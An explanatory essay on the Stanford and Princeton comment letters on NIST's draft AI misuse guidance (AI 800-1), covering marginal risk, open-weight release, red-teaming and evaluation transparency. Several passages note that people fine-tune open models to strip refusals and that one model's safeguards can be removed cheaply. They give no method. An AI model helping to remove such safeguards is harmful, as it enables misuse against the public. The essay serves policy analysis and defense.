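# The Stanford and Princeton comments on NIST's draft AI misuse guidance (NIST AI 800-1)

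## What did NIST's first draft ask of AI developers, and who answered it?

NIST AI 800-1 is a set of draft guidelines for companies that build very capable general-purpose AI models. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) published the first version in July 2024. AISI was then a new office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. The guidelines deal with deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help develop a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or generate sexual images of real people without their consent. AISI invited public comments, and a group of researchers at Stanford and another at Princeton each filed a letter on September 9, 2024, the last day to comment. Both groups relied on the idea of marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model or its release adds beyond what existing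 models and other technology already make possible.

### Where the guidance came from

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. It gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines to help developers carry out red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws by attacking it) and manage the safety of "dual-use foundation models". Such a model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. One example in the order is making it substantially easier for non-experts to acquire chemical or biological weapons. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

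AISI, which NIST had launched at Biden's direction, was responsible for the work. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, from May 2024, lists problems the Commerce Department wanted the institute to address, including a lack of standard metrics for the most advanced models and underdeveloped methods of testing them. In late August 2024, during the comment period, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that would let AISI examine their major new models before and after release.

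The guidelines were also voluntary. NIST published the first draft on July 26, 2024, 270 days after the order, and its *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* described the draft's contents as "voluntary best practices". Elsewhere in the order, however, Biden told the Commerce Department to require developers of dual-use foundation models to report to the government, and the reports were to include the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until the department set its own criteria, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. That June, AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under the plans in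 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

### How the draft works

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) sets out seven objectives, which are outcomes for developers to aim for, and 21 practices that can help achieve them. Each practice comes with recommendations on how to do it well and a list of documentation that the developer could show to the public or to selected parties as evidence. Practice 6.4, a fairly typical example, is to give outside safety researchers a safe harbor, and it belongs to the objective of learning about misuse after release. One recommendation is to publish a promise not to sue these researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. The matching documentation is a summary of that promise.

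AISI let developers replace any of these practices with others, provided they documented the substitutes in similar detail and explained why they worked at least as well. The draft covered only misuse risk, which its glossary defines as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. This excludes bias, false output and accidents. AISI wrote mainly for the companies that first develop a model, and only briefly addressed those that build products on top of it.

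Before setting out its objectives, the draft lists reasons why misuse risk is hard to measure. A cheap test may suggest a dangerous capability that a more realistic test then fails to confirm. An attacker often needs more than knowledge, such as physical infrastructure or a means of distribution. There were also few good ways to tell whether a safeguard would work in real conditions. AISI was therefore asking companies to base decisions on measurements that it considered immature.

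The first three objectives concern the period before a model exists. Under Objective 1, the developer anticipates misuse by drawing up "threat profiles", each matching a type of attacker with a capability and a malicious task. It estimates the harm that would follow and uses the record of similar models to predict what the planned model will be able to do. Under Objective 2, the developer decides what level of misuse risk it would find unacceptable, weighing benefits against risks, and plans how to stay below it. AISI did not propose a level. Under Objective 3, a developer that relies on keeping its model confidential should protect it from theft by outsiders and insiders, and should adjust or halt development until the risk of theft is within its threshold.

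Objective 4 is to measure the risk by testing the model's capabilities and having red teams try to get past its safeguards. AISI wanted these teams to be independent outside experts, and developers to compare the team's time, skill and resources with those of a real attacker and allow for any gap. Objective 5 covers the decision to release the model. Under Objective 6, developers watch for misuse after release, respond to incidents, protect employees who report problems, and reward outsiders who find them. Under Objective 7, they publish regular transparency reports and share verified cases of misuse with incident databases.

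### What the draft meant for open models

An open model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) classify a model as open based only on access to its weights, so its developer can withhold the code and training data and attach conditions to use.

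AISI wrote no chapter on such models, and the first draft's passages about them are scattered. This may be because the executive order had called for a separate public consultation and report to the President on the subject. Taken together, the passages lean toward caution.

Under Objective 5, the most important, a developer should widen access to a model, through an API or by releasing its weights, only when it has adequately managed the misuse risk. At a minimum, the risk must be within the developer's own tolerance. Under Practice 5.1, the developer works out what access an attacker would gain from each form of release. AISI warned that sharing weights "can significantly limit options to monitor for misuse" and to respond to it. It also warned that letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) through an API can significantly limit the options for stopping them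 from getting around the safeguards. Under Practice 5.3, the developer should consider changing, delaying or canceling the release if the risk looks too high.

The warning in Practice 5.1 is based on where the model runs. An API lets other people's software send prompts to a model on the developer's servers and receive its answers. Every request passes through the developer's systems, usually under an account that the developer can identify. The developer can run automated classifiers over prompts and answers, have staff review the suspicious ones, refuse a request, close an account or, in a bad case, withdraw the model. When someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer or a rented one, the prompts and answers stay there, and the developer sees nothing unless someone tells it.

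The developer also cannot take the model back. As Kapoor and colleagues explain, the developer can work with download sites to stop further copying, but existing copies remain and users can share them. Users can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Companies that host open models as a service are a partial exception, because they know which models they are running and could agree to some monitoring. This might catch a careless attacker, but it would do little to stop one with suitable hardware at home.

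Later evidence supports AISI on this point. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people have fine-tuned many open-weight models specifically to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards, and technical protections for these models remain immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes release as irreversible and safeguards as relatively easy to remove. It identifies careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest protection to remove afterwards.

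Objective 6 was hard to apply to open models. Practice 6.1 is to monitor distribution channels for misuse "where possible". For attackers who run the model independently, AISI recommended that developers consider "mechanisms other than" monitoring the channel and detecting misuse automatically, but it did not name any. Practice 6.2 is to respond to incidents, but the obvious responses, restricting access or strengthening the safeguards, don't affect a copy on someone else's machine. For that case, AISI sensibly advised developers to plan how known misuse would inform future development and release decisions, though this does nothing about the model already in circulation.

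Appendix B, a table of example safeguards, has a row on access to model weights. It says developers should consider when it is appropriate to make weights widely available, because afterwards the options for rolling back the model or preventing further sharing and modification are "severely limited". The case for openness is left to an endnote, which says that limits on access should be weighed against the benefits of openness for innovation and research, including safety research. The table also lists safeguards that open developers can use, such as filtering training data and using training methods that make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. Developers apply both before release, although AISI did not identify them as the safeguards most likely to remain effective afterwards.

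### The comparison AISI already made

Practice 1.2 asks developers to estimate how far their model would increase the scale, lower the cost or improve the effectiveness of an attack "compared to alternative resources that are available to that actor", such as other machine learning models and digital tools. Developers should also consider whether defenses elsewhere would stop the harm, no matter how easy the model made the attempt. AISI supported the comparison with alternatives by citing the paper by Kapoor and colleagues and a RAND study of biological attacks. It cited the Kapoor paper again for the point that existing tools may serve an attacker better than a foundation model would. AISI also cited it in the table row on weights, as a reason for caution about open models, because release is hard to undo.

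But AISI never used the term "marginal risk", and it placed the comparison near the start of the process, far from the release decision. The comparison still affects that decision, because the estimates from Practice 1.2 feed into the threshold that the developer sets under Objective 2, and that threshold governs release under Objective 5. A company that missed this connection could easily read Objective 5 as a question about the total risk of misuse, because no comparison appears there.

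Suppose a company wants to release the weights of a model that is no more capable than several that anyone can already download. Following Practice 1.2, it would probably conclude that attackers gain little, but following Practices 5.1 and 6.1, it would conclude that it would give up most of its means of monitoring and response. Both conclusions are correct, and AISI did not say which should carry more weight. The Princeton researchers acknowledged that the draft already had developers compare models, but still asked that developers assess marginal risk at the point of release.

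### Who answered

NIST formally invited comments through its *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), an August 8 notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Comments were due by September 9, and the notice included five optional questions. One was how the guidance could better reflect how misuse risk varies with the way a model is released, so AISI evidently knew that its treatment of open models might need work. The others were about the role of real-world monitoring, practical obstacles, documentation that would not expose trade secrets, and cooperation along the supply chain.

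NIST said in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, its January 2025 announcement of the second draft, that more than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society had submitted feedback. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, commented on behalf of the big AI developers in *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) did so for business at large. EPIC (2024), a privacy research center in Washington, and MIRI (2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI surpassing human intelligence, also commented, as did the AI Alliance, which favors open development.

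Rishi Bommasani, Alexander Wan, Yifan Mai, Percy Liang and Daniel E. Ho signed Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024). Liang directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, where Bommasani was society lead, and Ho, a law professor, ran the university's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab. Sayash Kapoor, Mihir Kshirsagar, Arvind Narayanan and Benedikt Stroebl signed the letter from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024). Narayanan, a computer scientist, directed the center, and Kshirsagar led its technology policy clinic. Both groups broadly welcomed the draft but asked for changes.

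The Stanford and Princeton letters were separate, and nobody signed both. Bommasani signed the Stanford letter, and Kapoor and Narayanan signed the Princeton one. Some of the signers had worked together before, though. Kapoor and Bommasani were the joint lead authors of the February 2024 paper that AISI cited, and Liang, Ho and Narayanan were among their co-authors. Researchers from the two universities had also led a joint response in March 2024 to a different request, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, for the separate government report on open models.

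## What is marginal risk, and what did the Princeton letter ask for?

In a four-page letter from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, Kapoor, Kshirsagar, Narayanan and Stroebl praised AISI's attention to transparency and access for researchers, then asked for three changes. They wanted developers to assess offensive AI agents as well as standalone models, help defend the places attackers target, and base release decisions on marginal risk.

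### Agents and attack surfaces

An agent is an AI system that takes actions and interacts with its surroundings over time, whereas a chatbot only answers prompts. The Princeton researchers thought that AISI's focus on individual models would miss the most likely forms of misuse. A language model can write about hacking techniques, but an agent built on the same model could find a flaw in a network, exploit it, adapt when a defense blocks it, and continue through several stages without human direction. They therefore asked developers to work out how their models might serve as components of such systems, and to prepare tests for cybersecurity, influence operations and autonomous weapons. They thought independent third parties were best placed to evaluate agents, and wanted developers to release testbeds so that outsiders could run the same tests on weaker models and open ones, which is necessary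 to measure how much risk a new model adds.

An attack surface is the place where an attack lands and can be stopped. For disinformation it is typically a social media platform, and for software flaws it may be the code that runs critical infrastructure. The Princeton researchers argued that many of the most effective defenses belong there, so testing the model is not enough. They suggested giving the programmers of critical software early access to new models to help them find and fix flaws. They also suggested that developers who watermark their models' text (hide a detectable pattern in it) share the detector with social media platforms, even if they don't release it to the public. The researchers admitted that skilled attackers could avoid detection by using open models, but they expected the detector to catch bots run by people with fewer resources.

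Anthropic has since tried early access for defenders on a large scale, though there is no sign that the letter influenced it. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled humans, and that it had committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. By May 22, according to *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. In June the company extended access to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding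 Project Glasswing*, 2026).

These numbers are good evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws, but weaker evidence that it makes software safer. Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws is now the bottleneck, and attackers can still find flaws that nobody has patched. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft had already warned developers planning staged releases about slow patching and old systems that can no longer receive updates. Glasswing also differs from part of what the Princeton researchers proposed. They suggested working with defenders as an alternative to delaying a release that would add little risk, whereas Anthropic gave defenders access to a model that it was keeping from the public.

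### Marginal risk in the release decision

The first draft called for comparing models only at the planning stage. The Princeton researchers wanted developers also to assess marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model. Their baseline included earlier models and other existing technology. To assess the danger of biological weapons, for example, a developer would compare its model with what people can find through search engines and Wikipedia.

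The Princeton letter asked that, when marginal risk is low, developers consider alternatives to delaying or halting the release, such as coordinating with the owners of attack surfaces and making society more resilient. It also asked them to develop methods for quantifying marginal risk and to update their assessments as more capable open models appear. The Stanford researchers made a related request about open release.

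The Princeton researchers had a technical reason to think that a new model may add less risk than its test scores suggest. An attacker can get more out of an older model by building tools for a particular task, such as a program that verifies code. The attacker can also use more inference computation, the computing power used to run a model after training, for example by letting the model try the same task many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An older model that succeeds 2% of the time would then have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, which is better than a newer model that succeeds half the time but gets only one attempt.

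In practice, attempts at the same problem are rarely independent, so the gain is usually smaller. The attacker also has to recognize a success and be able to keep trying after failures. That is realistic for someone testing an exploit on their own computer, but much less so against a closely monitored remote target. AISI drew this distinction in the second draft.

I would expect a developer to object that an attacker can give the new model the same tools and the same 100 attempts.

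A fair comparison uses each model's performance after elicitation, meaning the best performance someone can get out of it. The new model adds little if the old one already succeeds almost every time, but it can add a lot if the old one's chance of success per attempt is practically zero, since no feasible number of attempts would let the old model match it.

### How the framework works

The Princeton researchers took the concept of marginal risk from the 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which sets out six steps for assessing it in open models. Kapoor and colleagues based the steps on threat modeling, a standard method in computer security, and applied them to the example of attackers who use AI to find software vulnerabilities automatically.

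The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. In this case, they range from lone hackers to states. The analyst then assesses the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and they need to find only one usable flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them. Third, the analyst lists existing defenses. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one failure does not expose everything.

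The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models. Developers of closed models, unlike those of open ones, can monitor use, but Kapoor and colleagues doubted that monitoring would reliably catch this kind of misuse, because security staff look for vulnerabilities too. The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend against any new risk. They noted that language models could extend the reach of fuzzing tools and help defenders spot attacks.

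The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. Claude Mythos Preview gives reason to doubt that last assumption, even though it is a closed model. Project Glasswing can be understood as an attempt to preserve defenders' better access.

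The same steps can also lead to findings against open models. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, and non-experts could use those models far more easily than Photoshop. Because many image models run on a phone or laptop, the researchers thought it was generally infeasible to keep them out of circulation. They instead favored action against the fine-tuned models and the distribution of the images.

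When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Four, on spear-phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity, offered no evidence of marginal risk. Showing that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for instance, is not enough if the same information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues found the studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from November, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

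Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their framework is not complete enough to settle release decisions. It provides no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of openness, and it does not cover unforeseen dangers. The Princeton researchers left this caveat out of their letter, although a developer following their advice would need it.

### A trial that measured the difference

The best way to find out what a model adds is to give it to some people and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and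 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with AI did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a 26% reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

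The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than for no effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with AI tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models and more practiced users may do better. The trial measured laboratory performance, which is only one part of the risk of an attack.

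### Putting a number on it

In Appendix E of the second draft, which applies the guidance to cyberattacks, AISI gave a simple way to calculate marginal risk. A developer first estimates a baseline, the harm that a type of attack causes now. It then estimates how much a model would increase that harm by helping attackers carry out more attacks or succeed more often, or by enabling people who previously lacked the skill to attack.

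AISI's example is a model that automates a task taking up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period. If harm rises in proportion, the new risk is 1.25 times the baseline, and the marginal risk is the difference, 0.25 times the baseline. More generally, if a model saves a fraction *s* of the attacker's time, the marginal risk is *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) times the baseline.

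AISI did not expect real cases to be this simple. The increase could be smaller if each extra target is harder to break into than the last, or larger if cheaper attacks attract more attackers. For rare disasters, AISI suggested instead multiplying the harm by the increase in its probability.

The percentage alone can mislead. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attacks. A developer should therefore report the absolute increase in harm as well as the percentage.

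### What happens when the baseline moves

Suppose attackers can already download a model that saves them 15% of their time, so they carry out 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18, times as many attacks as they did without AI. The new model from AISI's example, which saves 20%, raises this to 1.25 times. That is an increase of 0.85 ÷ 0.80 − 1, or 6.25%, from just before its release. The new model's marginal risk has fallen from 25% to 6.25% because an earlier developer released something similar.

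The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases can add up. If ten releases in a row each cut the time an attack takes by 5% of the original time, attacks would take half as long after the tenth. No release would increase the number of attacks by more than 10% over the level just before it, so a company that tolerates a 10% increase would approve all ten, even though together they would double the number of attacks.

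The Princeton letter's definition is open to this objection because it counts already released models as part of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the danger of such baselines and finds that developers don't consistently say which kind they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the practice a "slippery slope", especially for open models, because their developers cannot withdraw them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns that total risk could rise undetected.

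Companies have already written moving baselines into their policies. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks used competitors' models as such baselines, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure, but doubt that a company can judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards well enough to make this comparison. They add that attackers may combine two models to do more harm than either would allow alone.

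Two of these researchers, Sophie Williams and Markus Anderljung, had helped write a comment from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, on the first draft. In it, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) advised developers not to release the weights of models more capable than all existing ones. This advice also relies on a comparison with what is already available, though they did not discuss marginal risk by name. They considered risk estimates too unreliable to determine whether to deploy a model, and preferred thresholds based on capabilities and safeguards.

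MIRI did not discuss marginal risk either. It argued that uncertainty often calls for greater caution, and that developers may need to deploy powerful models only in ways they can reverse, for example by offering an API instead of releasing the weights. It also proposed absolute limits, such as no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that a deployment leads to over 1,000 deaths, but acknowledged that nobody had a good way to check whether a model met them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) mentions the subject only in passing, noting that no public studies showed how far certain biological models "marginally increase misuse risk". The center did ask developers of such models to consider the risks of combining them with other models and tools.

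The best reply to the objection is to use two baselines. The moving baseline measures what a company would achieve by canceling a release. If the older model will stay available regardless, canceling the new one prevents only the last 6.25%, and it makes little sense to hold the company responsible for the rest. A fixed baseline, such as the risk without any language models, shows how far the total has risen and how much more defense society needs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a fixed baseline, first estimating the risk without language models and then what they add. Hong and colleagues also used a baseline without AI.

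A limit measured from the fixed baseline would stop the series of ten releases. If the limit were a 25% increase in attacks, the fourth release would reach it and the fifth would exceed it. But no company can enforce such a limit alone, since a rival could make the fifth release instead. The reply therefore solves the measurement problem raised by the objection, but not the problem of getting companies to act on the total.

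Developers also need to be careful about which models they count in the moving baseline. The Princeton researchers mentioned existing closed and open models together, but attackers may get much less help from a closed model if its safeguards work. Suppose the older model is closed and its safeguards reduce the time it saves attackers from 15% to 5%. Releasing the new model's weights would then increase attacks by almost 19%, three times the increase if anyone could download the older model.

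## What did the Stanford letter ask for, and what did it say about open models?

Stanford researchers Bommasani, Wan, Mai, Liang and Ho began their seven-page letter, which Stanford HAI published, by agreeing with the first draft. They called AISI's recommendations useful and actionable, and mostly asked for more detail on practices AISI had already included. Their three main recommendations were about reproducible evaluations, third-party evaluations, and monitoring after release.

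The researchers also asked for similar guidance for other actors in the supply chain, since developers can help reduce every kind of risk but are not always best placed to do it. They acknowledged that the executive order had focused on misuse, but asked for guidance on other risks as well, such as accidents and bias.

### One sentence on open models

The Stanford researchers observed that some of the guidance, such as monitoring an API, suits some ways of releasing a model better than others. They encouraged AISI to affirm explicitly that such guidance should not discourage developers from releasing models openly "absent evidence of marginal risk". They used the term "marginal risk" only there, at the end of their opening paragraph, while the Princeton researchers made it one of their three main requests.

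This is a modest request. The researchers did not ask AISI to exempt open models from any practice or to recommend open release, and neither university's letter described the draft as an unfair burden on open developers. The summary on Stanford's website, Stanford HAI's *Response to U.S. AI Safety Institute's Request for Comment* (2024), uses stronger language, referring to "ensuring the continued open release" of models, which AISI could hardly have done with voluntary guidelines.

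Still, the sentence would have been useful, because a company that cannot monitor its model after publishing the weights might conclude from the first draft that it should not publish them. AISI could have corrected that reading in a line or two.

### The reasoning behind it

The letter supports the request only with a footnote. Two of the documents cited in the footnote contain the reasoning, and both came out of the consultation on open models by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

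The earlier document is the joint Stanford-Princeton response of March 27, 2024, which Stanford HAI (2024) posted as *Response NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models*. Its 21 signers included Bommasani, Liang and Ho from the later Stanford letter and Kapoor, Kshirsagar and Narayanan from the Princeton one. They argued that anyone who says open models pose special risks must show how these models differ from closed models, search engines, Wikipedia and other existing technology. They considered the evidence too limited to support a decisive recommendation. The main exception was sexual imagery. They pointed to the nonconsensual images that Kapoor and colleagues had examined and to child sexual abuse material, for which they considered a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues a complete demonstration of marginal risk.

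The signers also thought restricting open models would sacrifice benefits. With an open model, a company can fine-tune on its own data without sending the data to anyone else, and researchers can do kinds of safety and security work that require the weights. The signers acknowledged that some safety research also requires the training data, and they did not expect open models to make the computing hardware market less concentrated.

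In this March response, the signers warned the government against imposing "greater burdens" on open developers than on well-resourced closed ones. Their example was making developers liable for what users do with a model that the developer cannot easily control. The September letters do not include this argument about burdens. By then, the Stanford researchers had reduced it to a point about evidence.

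The other document is NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published on July 30, 2024, four days after AISI's first draft. After receiving 332 comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence showed neither that restrictions on open weights were warranted nor that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be prepared to act, possibly by restricting access.

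NTIA's test of marginal risk had three conditions for restricting model weights. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models. It also had to be greater than the risk from open models already in circulation, because a new restriction would do little about those.

NTIA's conclusion broadly supports the Stanford sentence, but two of its remarks complicate it. The first is that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The second, which seems to me more serious, is that most research on what models can do uses models that are already out, so evidence that would justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release, when nobody can take the model back. Read literally, "absent evidence of marginal risk" favors the developer that has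 done the least testing. The phrase makes better sense if it means that someone has looked properly for marginal risk and found none, and the better evaluations the researchers requested would make that easier to do.

NTIA suggested testing the leading closed models to partly address the timing problem. Open models tend to reach similar capabilities within months or years, so these tests can give early warning of what open models will be able to do.

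### The evidence by late 2026

That interval has been short in cybersecurity. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. It was written by two Republicans, committee chairman Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China. They wrote that in September an American AI company had tested the newest open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu and found that it could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. NIST identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open model so far. According to the chairmen, removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

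The Stanford researchers' condition refers to this sort of evidence. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, unlike Mythos Preview. How much risk the release added depends on what attackers could already do with earlier open models and good tools. The chairmen also described breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. That case shows that criminals use open models, but not whether the attacks would have failed without one.

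The chairmen's main worry was dependence on China, not open models in general. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. So their report is a reason to doubt that the 2024 assessment of cyber risk still holds, but it does not weaken the case for judging open models by marginal risk.

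### Reproducible evaluations

The Stanford researchers' first recommendation concerned Practice 4.1, on measuring a model's capabilities. AISI had asked developers to document each evaluation with a "methodological description" detailed enough for someone to reproduce it. The researchers thought this was too vague to act on, because developers could interpret it in different ways and accidentally leave out something essential.

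For example, two teams could follow the same short description of a hacking test, but one might give the model a single attempt at each problem while the other gives it ten. The second team would probably report a much higher score for the same model.

The researchers wanted AISI to name the elements that developers should report, and gave five examples:

- how they collected the data
- how they preprocessed it
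- the prompts
- the inference parameters, meaning settings such as how much randomness goes into the model's answers
- any evaluator models, which are models used to grade the answers

They argued that even a good description is often not enough, because small implementation details can change the results. They therefore also asked companies to release the evaluation code, data, and evaluator models. A company with trade secrets to protect could release part of this, such as the code that turns test questions into prompts. They wanted the same approach for predictions of a planned model's capabilities, red-teaming, and tests of safeguards, with allowance for material that malicious actors could exploit.

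As evidence of the problem, the researchers cited the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose and which Bommasani helps to lead. By their count, only three of the 14 major developers in the May 2024 edition had externally reproducible evaluations of intentional harm, the index's term for roughly what AISI called misuse. The standard was fairly lenient. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) defined an evaluation as externally reproducible if the test data was public or described well enough for outsiders to build a reasonable substitute, and if the developer explained the procedure well enough to resolve any discrepancies. The 2024 edition kept that definition. A developer could also earn the point by giving a good reason for not making an evaluation reproducible.

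However, the number supports the complaint about vague descriptions less than it seems to. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) credited only four of the 14 developers with evaluating intentional harm at all. Apparently, three of those four met the standard, and the bigger problem was that the other ten had no such evaluation to reproduce.

The latest edition applies a stricter test, closer to what the letter proposed, that requires developers to disclose the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat their risk evaluations. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that companies now evaluate their flagship models extensively but often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40. Part of the drop may reflect the new indicators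 and the higher bar for several of them, both described in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The mix of companies also changed, but some companies had stopped disclosing certain information.

Developers that publish their models' weights are not necessarily open about testing or anything else. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release open models, averaged 81, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30.

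### Overlap between training and test data

A reproducible score can still mislead if the test questions were in the model's training data. The model may be recalling answers, in which case the developer will overestimate what it can do on new problems. AISI had advised developers to minimize this overlap between training and test data. The Stanford researchers also wanted developers to report publicly how much overlap remained, because efforts to remove it do not always succeed. In the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed the overlap.

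This request partly conflicts with the call to publish evaluation data, because questions posted online can easily end up in the next model's training data. A developer could reduce the problem by publishing its code and a sample of the questions while keeping the rest private, though this would make its results somewhat harder to reproduce.

On the other hand, publishing tests lets outsiders find faults in them. The researchers cited Xie and colleagues, who found that existing safety datasets used coarse categories and overrepresented some kinds of harm, and who proposed a scheme with 45 categories instead. Developers that see real use through an API can also write more realistic tests than academics can, so sharing those tests gives outsiders knowledge they would otherwise lack.

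### Evaluations by outsiders

The Stanford researchers wanted third parties to run their own evaluations because outsiders can then decide what to look for. They considered this a stronger form of accountability than reproducing a developer's evaluation, which shows whether the developer got its own test right but not whether it tested for the right thing.

Outsiders who test a closed model for dangerous behavior may have to break the company's terms of service, and the company can respond by closing their accounts or threatening to sue. The researchers noted that terms of service had already held back research on social media platforms, and that people doing good-faith computer security work had faced legal threats. They also cited a March 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which warned of similar "chilling effects" in AI.

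The Stanford letter welcomed the safe harbor for good-faith research in Practice 6.4 but asked AISI to specify what it should contain. The letter said developers should state what information is enough to show that research is in good faith, which of their terms do not apply to such research, and how much notice they expect before researchers publish. A developer that penalizes a researcher should justify the decision and provide a way to appeal.

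Without these details, a promise not to punish good-faith research lets the company decide afterwards what counted as good faith. An appeal to the same company is a limited remedy, but it forces the company to give reasons. Researchers need this protection less with open models, because they can test a downloaded copy without an account that the developer could close.

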